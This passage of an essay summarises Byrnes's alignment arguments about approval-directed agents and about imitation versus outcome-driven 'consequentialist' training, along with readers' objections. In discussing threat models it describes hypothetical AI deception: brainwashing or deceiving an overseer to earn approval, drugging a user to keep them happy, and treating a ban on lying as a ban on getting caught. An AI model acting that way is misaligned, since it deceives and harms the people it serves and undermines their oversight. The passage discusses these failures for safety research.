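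Approval-directed agents also differ from systems trained on outcomes in when they are judged. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains the advantage using an argument by Abram Demski. An agent that maximises a person's future approval might deceive or brainwash her to get it. An approval-directed agent asks what she thinks of the plan now, and she would presumably disapprove of a plan to brainwash her.

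Byrnes describes two difficulties. First, even one person in daily life considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so nobody could rate all of an AI's plans by hand. The agent would have to consult a learned model of its human supervisor's judgement, and that model might be wrong. Second, if the agent were inventing futuristic technology, the supervisor might not understand its ideas well enough to rate them. A commenter suggested rewarding the agent for explaining new concepts in terms that a simulated person could follow. Christiano proposed giving the supervisor AI assistance, so that her ability to judge plans would grow along with the agent's ability to act.

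Searching for the highest rating also makes errors of judgement more dangerous. If one possible action in 10,000 is harmful but looks excellent to the judge, a person who thinks of three options will rarely come across such an action, while an agent that compares a million will find about 100. The agent may well choose one of them because it looks so good. An imitator of the same person would be safer here, though less capable.

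Byrnes doubts that amplification can produce very powerful AI, but he thinks approval-direction may be worth saving. He compares it to human pride. Someone who admires an honest person may refuse to deceive that person, even when the deception would succeed and win praise, because he can imagine how that person would react to the plan. This suggests that a capable mind can be guided by the approval of someone it imagines. A reader objected that nothing would correct the imagined person if their approval drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was studying a mechanism that might help someone design safe AI, not offering a plan for it.

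### Byrnes on benign character and power

Byrnes, who also made the argument about continual learning, claims in his post on superintelligence that an AI's good character and its greatest powers come from different sources. An AI that does something impressive must have some way to find the few actions that work among a vast number that don't. He thinks only two ways could matter. The AI can copy skilled people, and so behave roughly as decently as they do, or it can have aims for the future and search for actions that achieve them, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do. He calls the second way *consequentialism*.

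He argues that such a search is ruthless by default. It can turn the harmless aim of keeping a user happy into a plan to drug the user, and it can treat a rule against lying as a rule against getting caught. He uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an AI that would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its aims, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

Byrnes attributes nearly all of current language models' ability to imitation, partly because of findings by Karan and Du and by Yue's team about what base models can already do. He sees two possible futures. If language models keep relying mainly on imitation, they will stay fairly benign but never reach superintelligence, and developers will eventually build another kind of AI that does. If developers find a way to push language models far beyond human knowledge, they will do it through consequentialism, which will make the models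 ruthless. He expects the first but thinks both end badly, because an AI that can found new sciences and industries would be too valuable for developers to stop at imitation.

One reader objected that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning, so evidence from earlier models may be out of date. In reply to another reader who raised a similar point, Byrnes said that what matters is whether the effects of imitation have faded, not how much computation is spent on each kind of training. He would definitely be puzzled if a company trained a model on outcomes alone and it turned out benign, and probably puzzled if a model stayed benign after its written reasoning had stopped resembling any language. He might also be puzzled by benign models whose solutions a base model would essentially never produce, however cleverly someone sampled from it.

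Other readers pointed out that people pursue goals and built a civilisation, yet most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agreed and credited innate social drives. He thought a comparable solution for AI probably exists but nobody has found it yet. A more optimistic reader thought it more likely than not that developers could keep a model's character intact by continuing to train the model as it learned. Byrnes replied that a system that learns for centuries without human input needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, and that this standard would gradually outweigh the character it started with.

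Another suggestion was to have a well-behaved model think for a long time, then train it on its own best work. This resembles amplification and would offer a third route to high ability if it worked. Byrnes expects it to fail because the model would also learn from its mistakes as if they were correct, then build on them in the next round. Nobody in the discussion offered an experiment showing how far this process could go.

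Byrnes may also overstate the choice between imitation and consequentialism, since a system can combine them. The chess program Allie already balances predicted results against resemblance to human moves. A developer could choose a mixture that gained some ability and kept most of the human behaviour. However, the competitive pressure would remain, because a rival could always give more weight to results. A system that departed only slightly from human behaviour on average could also still depart from it disastrously in rare cases.

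Today's leading models are mixtures of this kind, learning first from human text and later from outcomes. Their success shows that the two methods work well together, which makes it harder for a pure imitator to compete, but it doesn't show how much of their ability comes from each. The source of their conduct is just as hard to trace. A model might be honest because it copied honest people or because later training rewarded honesty, and cheating could also come from either source. A better test would follow one base model through increasing amounts of outcome-based training and measure its ability and conduct at each stage. If it became much more capable than any sampling method could make the base model, and behaved no worse, that would be evidence against Byrnes's view.
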